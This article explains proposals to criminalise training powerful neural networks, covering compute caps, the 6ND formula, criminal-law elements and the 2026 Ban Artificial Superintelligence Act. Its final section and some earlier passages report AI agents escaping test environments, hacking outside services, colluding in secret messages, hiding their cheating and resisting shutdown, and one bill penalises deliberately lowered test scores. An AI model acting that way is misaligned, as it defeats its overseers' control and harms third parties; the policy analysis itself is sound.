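# Proposals to make training neural networks a crime: definition, enforcement and civil liberties

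## What would it mean to ban the training of a neural network?

A ban on training neural networks would make it illegal to create certain AI models, regardless of how they were later used. Researchers, campaigners and some legislators have proposed such bans for the most powerful models, and several of them want prison sentences for violators. The most developed proposal is a US bill of September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would permanently forbid artificial superintelligence (roughly, a system that outperforms people at most mental tasks) and pause work on systems whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations.

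### Weights, training and use

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. A sentence or an image enters the network as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. In a language model, the last layer gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Engineers measure a network's size by its number of parameters, nearly all of which are weights. Large language models have many billions of parameters.

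Developers choose the network's structure, usually fill it with random weights, and then start a training run, the computation that sets the weights from data. In the forward pass, the computer takes a batch of text and calculates the network's prediction for each next token. It then compares the predictions with the real text. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to find which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and it shifts every weight slightly in that direction. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

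*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, distinguishes this first stage, pre-training, from later work on the same weights. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of a particular task, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score for each answer guides the next change to the weights. According to the article, these later steps use far less computation than pre-training.

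Training produces a file of weights. To use the model, someone loads the file and gives it a prompt, and the computer makes only forward passes, which leave the weights unchanged. Each request takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, although over the life of a popular product the requests can add up to more than the training run. Anyone with a copy of the file can run it on suitable machines without further training. A ban on training would therefore leave existing models usable, unless the same law also restricted their use.

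### Why punish creation and not only use?

Supporters of a ban fear that training alone could produce a system beyond human control, before anyone had sold or used it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) makes this argument in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. More training computation has reliably yielded more capable systems, though no one can predict which new abilities a larger run will bring. Companies also use each generation of models to help build the next. Aguirre expects this process to end in systems more capable than whole human institutions, which those institutions almost certainly could not control. A law against misuse would then come too late, because the danger would no longer depend on a human user whom the law could deter. He also points out that anyone with full access to a model's weights can remove its safety measures by further training, so a theft or leak would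 make those measures ineffective. He proposes an indefinite hard limit on the computation that goes into any one network, and compares this to humanity's choice not to pursue human cloning and advanced biological weapons, though it could have.

Recent incidents give the fear some support. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes incidents that the bill's sponsors cite, including OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened without any customer misusing the models. But OpenAI was running them at the time, so the incident is evidence that operating a model before release can be dangerous, and only indirect evidence against training. Stricter rules on testing might address that danger. Training and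 operation overlap in reinforcement learning, however, because the model has to act before the computer can score it.

Opponents argue that training is computation on data, often done in a private building, and injures nobody by itself, so prison sentences would punish people for creating a risk rather than causing harm. Scientists also train models to find out how they work, and a ban could delay benefits in fields such as drug discovery. Opponents also raise international competition, since a purely American ban would leave foreign laboratories free to continue. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, answers that the United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop development elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*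 (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass, given Washington's preoccupation with China's technology and the White House's hostility to sweeping oversight.

Others doubt the danger itself. Part of the worry is that abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored almost nothing on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Critics attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The article argues in response that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a driverless car crashes. Doubters can also point to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which has been in wide public use without a catastrophe. Aguirre cites an estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations for that model, which is above the bill's figure.

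Much of the disagreement is about whether smaller failures would precede a large one. If they would, legislators could watch for them and tighten the rules on testing and use in time. If a single training run could produce a system that nobody can switch off, only a rule about training would apply early enough.

### How to measure a training run

These proposals measure training runs in operations, or FLOP. An operation is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Chip makers advertise a chip's speed in operations per second, but the size of a training run is the total number of operations, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds* likens to the distance a car has travelled.

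A short formula gives a good estimate of that total:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) shows where the 6 comes from. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, essentially one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about six.

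Suppose two companies each train a model on 15 trillion tokens. The first company's model has 70 billion parameters and the second's has 400 billion.

- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations
- 400 billion parameters: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of operations anyone may use for one training run. A cap of 10^25 operations would allow the first company's run but prohibit the second's. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the cap would limit size to about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would also reach the cap if its developer kept training it, to about 24 trillion tokens in total.

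Investigators can also estimate computation from the hardware. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, accepts the 6ND estimate but also lets companies calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. One worked example assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish the 70-billion run in about 15 days and the 400-billion run in about 84. The 400-billion run would pass 10^25 operations on the 24th day.

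Both methods are approximate. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations in three of Meta's Llama 2 models component by component, and its totals were 12, 13 and 20 per cent higher than 6ND. Differences of that size would not change the result for the two companies above, but they would for a third company whose model had 100 billion parameters. The formula gives 9.0 × 10^24 operations for its training run, which is under the cap, but a total 20 per cent higher would be 1.08 × 10^25, which is over it.

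Reinforcement learning complicates the count further. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still counts six operations per parameter per token for ordinary training of dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For reinforcement learning, it adds one forward pass to generate the model's answers and another to compare them with a reference model, for a total of about ten operations per parameter for each token of those answers.

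### Four things the law could do

For the company planning a 400-billion-parameter model, the mildest legal tool is a reporting duty. It applies when training would use more than a set number of operations, called a compute threshold, but it doesn't forbid the training. The European Union's AI Act sets such a threshold at 10^25 operations. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* explains that the company should estimate its total before pre-training starts and notify the EU's AI Office if the estimate is above the threshold. The company then has further duties, such as assessing the model's risks, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that neglect them.

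Under a licensing system, training is unlawful unless an authority has given the company permission. The authority can refuse permission, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. The 2026 bill calls its licence for AI companies a charter.

Under a civil prohibition with fines, the company cannot get permission to train the model. If it does so anyway, the government can ask a court to stop the run and make the company pay, but nobody goes to prison. The nearest American example covers the release of models, not their training. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. If a legislature applied that minimum to training above a cap of 10^25,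 the company would be in violation for about 61 days of its 84-day run and would owe about $61 million. A rich company might treat that as a cost of the project.

Making training a crime puts the executives and engineers responsible at personal risk of arrest, prosecution and prison. A conviction also carries public condemnation, which a company cannot bear for an employee. Legislatures often combine regulation with criminal penalties, for example by requiring a licence and making it a crime to act without one.

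### What makes something a crime

A criminal offence normally has a forbidden act, a mental element and a penalty. For a training ban, the act could be starting a run that will exceed the cap, or exceeding it. The second company would commit the offence on day one if the act were starting the run, but not until day 24 if it were exceeding the cap. An inspector who arrived on day ten would therefore have a criminal case only if starting the run were the offence.

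The mental element, which lawyers call *mens rea*, is what the accused must have known, intended or risked. Suppose the chief engineer of the 100-billion-parameter run used the standard formula, got 9.0 × 10^24 and believed in good faith that the run was legal, but a fuller count put it over the cap. If the offence requires knowledge that the run exceeded the cap, she is innocent. If it requires only recklessness, meaning that she consciously ignored a substantial and unjustified risk, her guilt depends on whether she realised how close the total might be to the cap and went on regardless. Under strict liability, which needs no proof of knowledge, intent or carelessness, she is guilty. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the 2026 bill would apply to certain decision-makers who violate it recklessly.

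The penalty can include fines, prison and the loss of property connected with the offence. A company cannot go to prison, so the sponsors of the 2026 bill propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces the company to dissolve.

Courts demand more of a criminal law than of a regulation because the consequences are so severe. In an ordinary American civil case, the claimant must show that its version of events is more likely than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt, a rule that the US Supreme Court derived from the Constitution in *In re Winship* (1970). A criminal law must also give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and American courts strike down one that doesn't as void for vagueness. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that it tolerates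 more vagueness in civil laws because misunderstanding them has less severe consequences.

A regulator can accept rough numbers. The European Commission asks only that a company's estimate be accurate to within 30 per cent and that the company record its assumptions. For the 100-billion-parameter run, that margin gives a range of 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 operations, which includes the cap. An official could ask for better records or treat the model as covered to be safe. A criminal court could do neither. The statute would have to specify the counting method in advance, and the prosecution would have to prove that the total under that method exceeded the cap.

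## Who has proposed a ban, and with what penalties?

Many people who want to stop large training runs have never proposed prison terms. The first proposals, in 2023, relied on treaties and controls on chips. Prison terms appeared in American drafts in 2024, mostly for people who defy a regulator's decision.

### Limits without prison, 2023

In March 2023 more than 1,000 executives and researchers signed an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They proposed no penalty.

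In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME magazine, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) said a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he declined to sign the letter calling for one because he thought its demands were too weak. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips on which developers train models), track every GPU sold and cap the computation anyone could use for training. He gave no number for the cap, but he wanted it lowered over the years because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations.

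Yudkowsky proposed that states enforce a ban against one another. If a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He proposed no criminal sentence for the engineers working there. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter thought the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance of catastrophe above 99 per cent. For someone who put it below 20 per cent, as the commenter believed most AI experts did, it was "absolutely insane". Another pointed out that Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. As a third commenter replied, neither country had nuclear weapons, so the examples are weak evidence about what would follow a strike on China.

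Yudkowsky returned to the subject three years later in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026). He distinguishes lawful force, which people can predict and avoid by obeying known rules, from individual violence, which he rejects as wrong and useless. He proposes gathering the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has drafted a treaty to do this. He also argues that a ban must apply everywhere, because if one company closed, its researchers would move to another and its rivals would buy the chips.

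Aguirre set out a more detailed scheme in his essay of November 2023. He proposed a compute cap of N yottaFLOP, where one yottaFLOP is 10^24 operations. He left N open but suggested that 10 yottaFLOP, or 10^25 operations, might mark the boundary between models that compete with people and models that surpass them. The count would include the computation used to prepare the data and to train any earlier network that went into the new one, which would make it harder to divide one large run into several small ones. He also wanted to limit the speed of finished models, because people cannot supervise a system that works far faster than they do.

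Under his plan, the US government would first ask companies to stop all runs above the cap. Within about a year, companies would have to register every run larger than one hundredth of the cap. Chip makers would also build in controls so that a large cluster would work only with regular permission from a remote "custodian", which would be or include the manufacturer. The custodian would report how much computation it had allowed, and officials could check that figure against the register. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then set up a UN agency with the same powers. Finally, the cap would become law in every member country, and the agency could refuse permission for any computation beyond it.

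Both companies in the earlier example would have to register, since registration would start at 10^23 operations. If the cap were 10^25, the 70-billion-parameter run could finish, but the 400-billion-parameter run would lose its permission on the 24th day and its chips would stop. Aguirre names no fine or prison term for the company, and would have little need of one if the hardware controls worked. The cap would affect few other people, because the best consumer graphics card of 2023 would need roughly a thousand years to perform 10^25 operations.

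Aguirre admits that the cap would become less effective over time. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after five years a training run at the cap could match one that had once needed nearly 100 times as many operations (2.5^5 ≈ 98). Legislators would then have to lower the cap, as Yudkowsky proposed. That is awkward for a criminal offence, because a run of the same size could be lawful one year and lead to a prison sentence the next.

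### Prison terms in the drafts of 2024

The first American draft came from a government contract. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* reports that the US State Department commissioned a plan from Gladstone AI, a small safety company whose staff spoke to more than 200 people, including national security officials and executives at the leading laboratories. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) delivered the plan, *Defense in Depth*, in February 2024, with a disclaimer that its views were not those of the State Department.

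TIME reported that the plan would have Congress outlaw training above a limit set by a new federal agency. One suggestion was to set it just above the computation used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. TIME also reported that the plan raised the possibility of jail for people who publish the weights of powerful models. Critics focused on the numbers, but a reply in *On the Gladstone Report* says they were only illustrations. The agency would have had to set an actual limit before anyone could be convicted of exceeding it.

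The fullest set of offences came a few weeks later in the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. The Center wrote it in the hope that a legislator would introduce it, and presented it as corresponding to one part of the Gladstone plan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the bill clause by clause in *RTFB*.

Under the bill, a new federal agency would sort AI systems into levels of concern. Anyone training a system with 10^24 operations or more would have to register the plan in advance and test the system every month. If the system reached 80 per cent on certain tests of dangerous abilities, training would have to stop, because the system would now count as "high-concern". A high-concern system needs a separate permit for its hardware, its training, the possession of its weights and its release. This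 is a licensing system, with prison for people who defy it:

- A felony, with 10 to 25 years in prison, covers anyone who trains after the agency has refused a permit, knowingly breaks a permit's conditions, knowingly lies in an application or ignores an emergency order.
- A misdemeanour, with six months to a year, covers anyone who uses or improves a frontier model without a permit, knowingly files an incomplete application or deliberately lowers a model's test scores to escape scrutiny. It also covers some reckless failures to meet requirements.

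Mowshowitz noticed that these two lists could discourage companies from applying for a permit, because training without ever applying is a misdemeanour, while training after a refusal is a felony. He otherwise defended the long sentences because the government would have to prove that the accused knowingly broke the rules. He agreed that ten years would often be too much for an engineer who disregarded a permit's conditions, but not for someone who trained a model that threatened human survival.

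The permit system could also become a ban. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year and then suspend permits, seize weights or order a general moratorium. Anyone who was able to comply but kept training would commit the felony.

The bill had no sponsors in Congress on the day it was released, according to a Politico report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). A year later the Center for AI Policy offered a new text, the Responsible AI Act, which its *Model Legislation* page describes as a bill about testing requirements.

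Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed a narrower criminal offence. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either broadly capable or designed for fields such as biology and nuclear technology. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach that threshold, so both companies in the earlier example would have fallen below it.

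Before releasing a covered model, the developer would have had to run an official evaluation and notify a new office in the Commerce Department, which would then have had 90 days for any review. The head of the office could have prohibited deployment if the model posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that the developer had not reduced enough. A person who knowingly deployed it anyway would have faced up to 10 years in prison. Other violations of the bill would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

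The senators defined deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore train the model and use it internally without committing the crime. The offence would probably not have covered the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

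### A statement and a building freeze, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and had also organised the 2023 letter, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. The statement did not specify a limit on the number of operations, a penalty, an enforcer, or who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

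Someone can sign such a statement and still oppose prison, since a government might enforce the prohibition by refusing licences, controlling chips or suing companies. The Future of Life Institute (2026) itself later published a model bill, in July, that relies on lawsuits. A developer who releases weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from them. Victims could sue, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties. But such lawsuits come after the harm, and the statement's signatories feared a catastrophe that might leave no one able to sue.

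The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would instead stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. These include any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The freeze would last until Congress passes laws on approving AI products before release, sharing the gains with workers, and protecting electricity bills, the environment and local communities.

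Training would remain legal under the bill, so the company with 10,000 H100 chips could still complete its 84-day run in an existing building. A longer freeze would limit the growth of training runs only indirectly, and it would equally limit capacity for ordinary AI use. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill contains no fine or prison term of its own.

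The bill would also require the Commerce Department to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres or large-scale training to countries without comparable laws. Yudkowsky says he told the people behind a proposed national data-centre ban that superintelligence in a data centre abroad could kill Americans just as easily, and that they then added such a provision. Six months later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar targeted AI development itself in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which sets prison terms of up to 20 years.

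### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Limit | Punishment | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Large training runs, worldwide | A falling ceiling, no number | None for individuals; airstrikes on illegal data centres | States, under an international agreement |
| Aguirre, November 2023 | Training above a cap; running models above a set speed | N × 10^24 operations, N left open | None named | US agency and chip makers, later a UN agency |
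| Harris and colleagues, February 2024 | Training above a limit | For the agency to set | Possible jail for publishing weights | New federal agency |
| Center for AI Policy, April 2024 | Training high-concern systems without a permit | Based on abilities; registration from 10^24 operations | 10 to 25 years for felonies; 6 to 12 months for misdemeanours | New federal agency |
| U.S. Senate bill, December 2024 | Deploying a model after an official prohibition | More than 10^26 operations | Up to 10 years; fines of up to $1 million a day for other violations | Commerce Department and Attorney General |
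| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No number | None named | None named |
| U.S. Senate bill, March 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Use at scale, or more than 20 megawatts with AI-type equipment | None named | Secretary of Energy |

None of the bills in the table provides for life imprisonment, although some campaigners have called for it.

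### Who opposes a ban, and why

The most powerful opponent is President Donald Trump, who can veto a bill. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He expects AI to matter more than the Industrial Revolution and does not want to stifle its growth. In the same speech he ordered federal documents to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so he may have meant AI in general, not the systems that Sanders wants to forbid, but he rejected restraint in either case.

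The positions of the heads of the large AI companies are less clear. Sanders listed several of them in his data-centre bill as having called for regulation or pauses. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the leading developers needed some coordination and that the world needed an effective regulatory framework.

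These commitments are weaker than their place in the bill suggests. Hassabis and Amodei each made their support depend on what others did, and Altman's proposed coordination would manage the arrival of superintelligence, whereas a ban would prevent it. Hassabis and Amodei's condition makes commercial sense, since a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. An American criminal law would remove part of this problem by binding all American companies at once, but it could not assure them that Chinese laboratories had stopped.

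Libertarians object to the government's power to forbid a model before anyone has used it. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", a term for official bans on speech before it takes place. Matt Mittelsteadt attacked a clause under which courts would amend any unconstitutional part of the law instead of striking it down, which he saw as a claim that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply. thezvi thought the clause reasonable and complained that critics like Duffield condemn nearly every bill in the same terms, which makes it hard to tell when they are right.

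According to FXStreet's *AI safety group proposes criminal liability on developers*, Neeraj Agrawal of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, objected that the model bill would make open-source developers criminally liable. These developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The objection is understandable, because a permit applicant would need a plan to trace the model, keep it out of countries without adequate safety laws, prevent dangerous modifications and shut it down if necessary. A developer who has published the weights can do none of this. The drafters also asked officials to weigh the benefits of "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development", but Mowshowitz could not see how an open model at the high-concern level could ever qualify for a permit.

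He accepted that result because he thinks such models are dangerous. He did not expect to persuade the investor Marc Andreessen or the AI researchers Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun, since advocates of open weights value the freedom to change and share a model. He says they see no serious risk of catastrophe to weigh against that freedom. He conceded that anyone who sees the risk that way should oppose every version of the bill.

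## What would the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act make a crime?

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, impose a pause on the largest systems, and forbid any AI system that has one of six traits that could lead to superintelligence.

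The bill covers much more than training. According to Del Schlangen's critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a listed trait, and deployment would include use inside the company that built it. The 2024 Senate bill was far narrower and concerned only access outside the developer's custody. OpenAI's private tests, in which its models broke into Hugging Face, would probably count as deployment under the new bill, and an investor who paid for the model could also violate it.

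### Two definitions of superintelligence

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of artificial superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary issued with the announcement, included systems that only equal human beings. The sponsors' release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human beings.

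| | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" humans | "exceeds" humans |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that someone could upgrade | Included, if the system "can easily be modified" to reach that level | Not mentioned |
| Danger to humanity | Able to plan and execute its disempowerment | Able to destroy or disempower it |
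| Danger to government | "overthrowing or undermining" it | "overthrowing" it |

Suppose examiners compared AI models with people in 100 domains. A model that equals people in 60 domains and beats them in another 20 would easily meet the September summary's definition, but not the later one, because it beats people in only a fifth of the domains. A model that beats people in 40 domains and does worse in the other 60 might also meet the September definition, since 40 domains could be "a broad range", but it would not meet the later one, since 40 out of 100 is not "most".

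The words about modification would have mattered to developers who publish their weights. A model might beat people in 45 of the 100 domains, and a week of fine-tuning might raise that to 55. Under the earlier wording, its developer has already built a superintelligence, whereas under the later wording the model becomes one only when somebody does the fine-tuning. The later wording is fairer to the developer, who is no longer responsible for every improvement a stranger might make. But it would also let a company stop training just below the threshold and publish the weights for others to fine-tune past it.

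According to Stan, who worked from the bill itself, the narrower definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Either part is enough, so a system with mediocre general abilities would be illegal if it could, for example, design and release a lethal pandemic. The test concerns what a system can do, so a system that met it would be illegal even if it had always obeyed its owners. The later discussion of definitions covers whether a court could apply this test.

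### The six traits

The bill separately bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", so the narrower definition leaves out less than it seems to. Schlangen reports that the term means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. Having any one of them makes a system illegal.

The first trait on the list is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Stan also mentions a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. The sponsors have also mentioned models that could develop biological or chemical weapons. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said at the announcement that the ban would cover systems able to subvert shutdown commands.

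Schlangen's main objection is that this list would outlaw models already in use, if the sponsors are right about what those models can do. He cites their release of 23 September, where they said that existing models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is nearly the wording of the first trait.

A company could reply that a press release does not settle what a statute means. To automate "the process" of research may mean doing all of it, from choosing the question to judging the result, and a model that writes code for human researchers does only part. But the bill also covers models that "greatly accelerate" research, and the company would find it harder to argue that its model does not do that. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast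 as it had found for March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. If that is right, AI use alone made progress more than 50% faster. Schlangen concedes that people could argue about whether that is "greatly", so an engineer might not know before starting work whether it could send her to prison.

The number of operations matters less under the permanent ban because, as Schlangen describes it, the ban depends on what a system can do and has no minimum size. The company from the earlier sections that trained a 70-billion-parameter model with 6.3 × 10^24 operations would be below the limit for the pause, but it would still violate the permanent ban if its model turned out to be good at hacking. On a literal reading, a student who had downloaded the weights would also violate the ban, because it covers possession. She would be hard to convict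 if she did not know what the model could do, but she would risk conviction if she kept the file after finding out.

### The pause and the permits that follow

The pause would start immediately and apply to "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations, so the company planning a 400-billion-parameter model could not go ahead. In the European Union, reaching the same threshold only triggers extra duties.

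The definition covers the system as a whole, so a company probably couldn't avoid the pause by training in small steps. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, less than 0.01 per cent of the original run, but the model would still be an advanced system because of its earlier training. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in an existing model may need to train the model further to suppress it. A strict pause would forbid that too, so a workable one would need an exception for repairs.

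Stan reports that the pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. There is no fixed end date, so nobody can tell how long the pause would last. Congress would have to fund the department, and the president would have to fill its senior posts. A president who wanted AI development to resume would have good reason to hurry, but one who preferred the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty, without any action by Congress.

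According to Stan, once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department before building or selling advanced AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that advanced systems would also need federal approval before deployment. The company with the 400-billion-parameter model would therefore need approval for itself and later for its model. A charter is simpler than the four separate permits in the Center for AI Policy's model bill, but it gives the department more power over a company, since losing it would presumably end all the company's advanced AI work and not just one project.

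The department would also have powers over models that already exist. According to the sponsors' summary, it would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage from development to use. Officials would supervise the removal of any such capability they found, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. An advisory board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice.

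For software, destruction presumably means deleting every copy of the weights. Officials could check this at a company that had kept the weights on its own machines, but they could do little about a model that thousands of people had downloaded or that someone had stolen. Removing a single capability is less drastic but harder to verify, because an ability that training has suppressed may come back with further training. These difficulties may be why the bill forbids possession as well as development. A ban on possession lets the government prosecute people who keep a dangerous model, even when it can't show who made it.

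### Who could go to prison

According to the sponsors' release, the Act would penalize "any person or entity that attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause and the bans. A company could therefore be penalized for trying to build superintelligence even if it failed, or for splitting one forbidden training run among several subsidiaries.

The Act would set a maximum sentence of twenty years. The felonies proposed by the Center for AI Policy carried a minimum of ten, so Sanders and Casar would give judges more room for leniency, even though their offences cover more conduct. The Los Angeles Times reports that the maximum applies "in some cases", which implies that other violations carry lower penalties. The sponsors say the twenty-year figure is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

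Accounts of the bill's text suggest that prosecutors would mainly pursue the people in charge. Schlangen refers to policymakers at federally chartered AI companies, which is consistent with the earlier report in Tom's Guide. He also reports that recklessness would be enough. An executive who orders the 400-billion-parameter run during the pause, knowing its size, would violate the bill deliberately. The head of the 100-billion-parameter company would be reckless if his engineers warned him that a full count could put their run over the limit and he told them to continue without checking. A jury could convict him if the total did exceed the limit.

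Engineers who carry out these orders face more legal risk than the talk of decision-makers implies. The release refers to "any person", which includes engineers. Even if the offence applies only to those who make company policy, general federal law also punishes anyone who intentionally helps another person commit a crime. An engineer who knew that the run was illegal and kept it going might be guilty on that basis, though one who reasonably believed that the company had permission would have a much better defence.

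Restricting the offence to executives is kinder to employees, but it could make the bill less effective. Executives need skilled staff to break the law, and staff who risk prison have a reason to refuse or to report the plan.

Companies face the "corporate death penalty", which would dissolve the company and cancel its charter, according to MeriTalk's report at the time of the announcement. "Charter" could mean the corporate charter, the document that creates a company, usually under the law of an American state. It could also mean the bill's charter, a federal permit to work on advanced AI. A laboratory that does nothing else might not survive the loss of either. Google or Meta could still sell advertising without the permit, but dissolution would end businesses that have little to do with superintelligence. A judge might hesitate to go that far over one research team's training run.

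### The incidents behind the bill

Sanders and Casar justify these penalties with a series of incidents that became public in the summer of 2026. The most serious happened at OpenAI. Sanders's office says the public learned in July that more than 1,000 of the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what they had done. MeriTalk reports that the models accessed Hugging Face and four other public services.

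The office quotes some of the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective". Such fragments are alarming, but they don't reliably show why the agents acted as they did. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, and that they tried to hide their cheating and coordination. OpenAI's instructions were therefore clear enough for the models to recognise the violation, but did not prevent it.

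Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from outside firms' test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models hacked another company after a test setup mistake gave it internet access. The sponsors also mention that people have used AI to create new viruses, and infer that it could help make bioweapons that kill tens of millions. They give no details of the viruses, and a new virus is not necessarily dangerous to people.

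These cases are good evidence for treating the ability to hack as a warning sign, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because none of the models involved met the sponsors' definition of it. The cases also happened during tests, and at least one began with an ordinary human mistake. Sanders and Casar could answer that if companies cannot contain the models they have, they should not build stronger ones.

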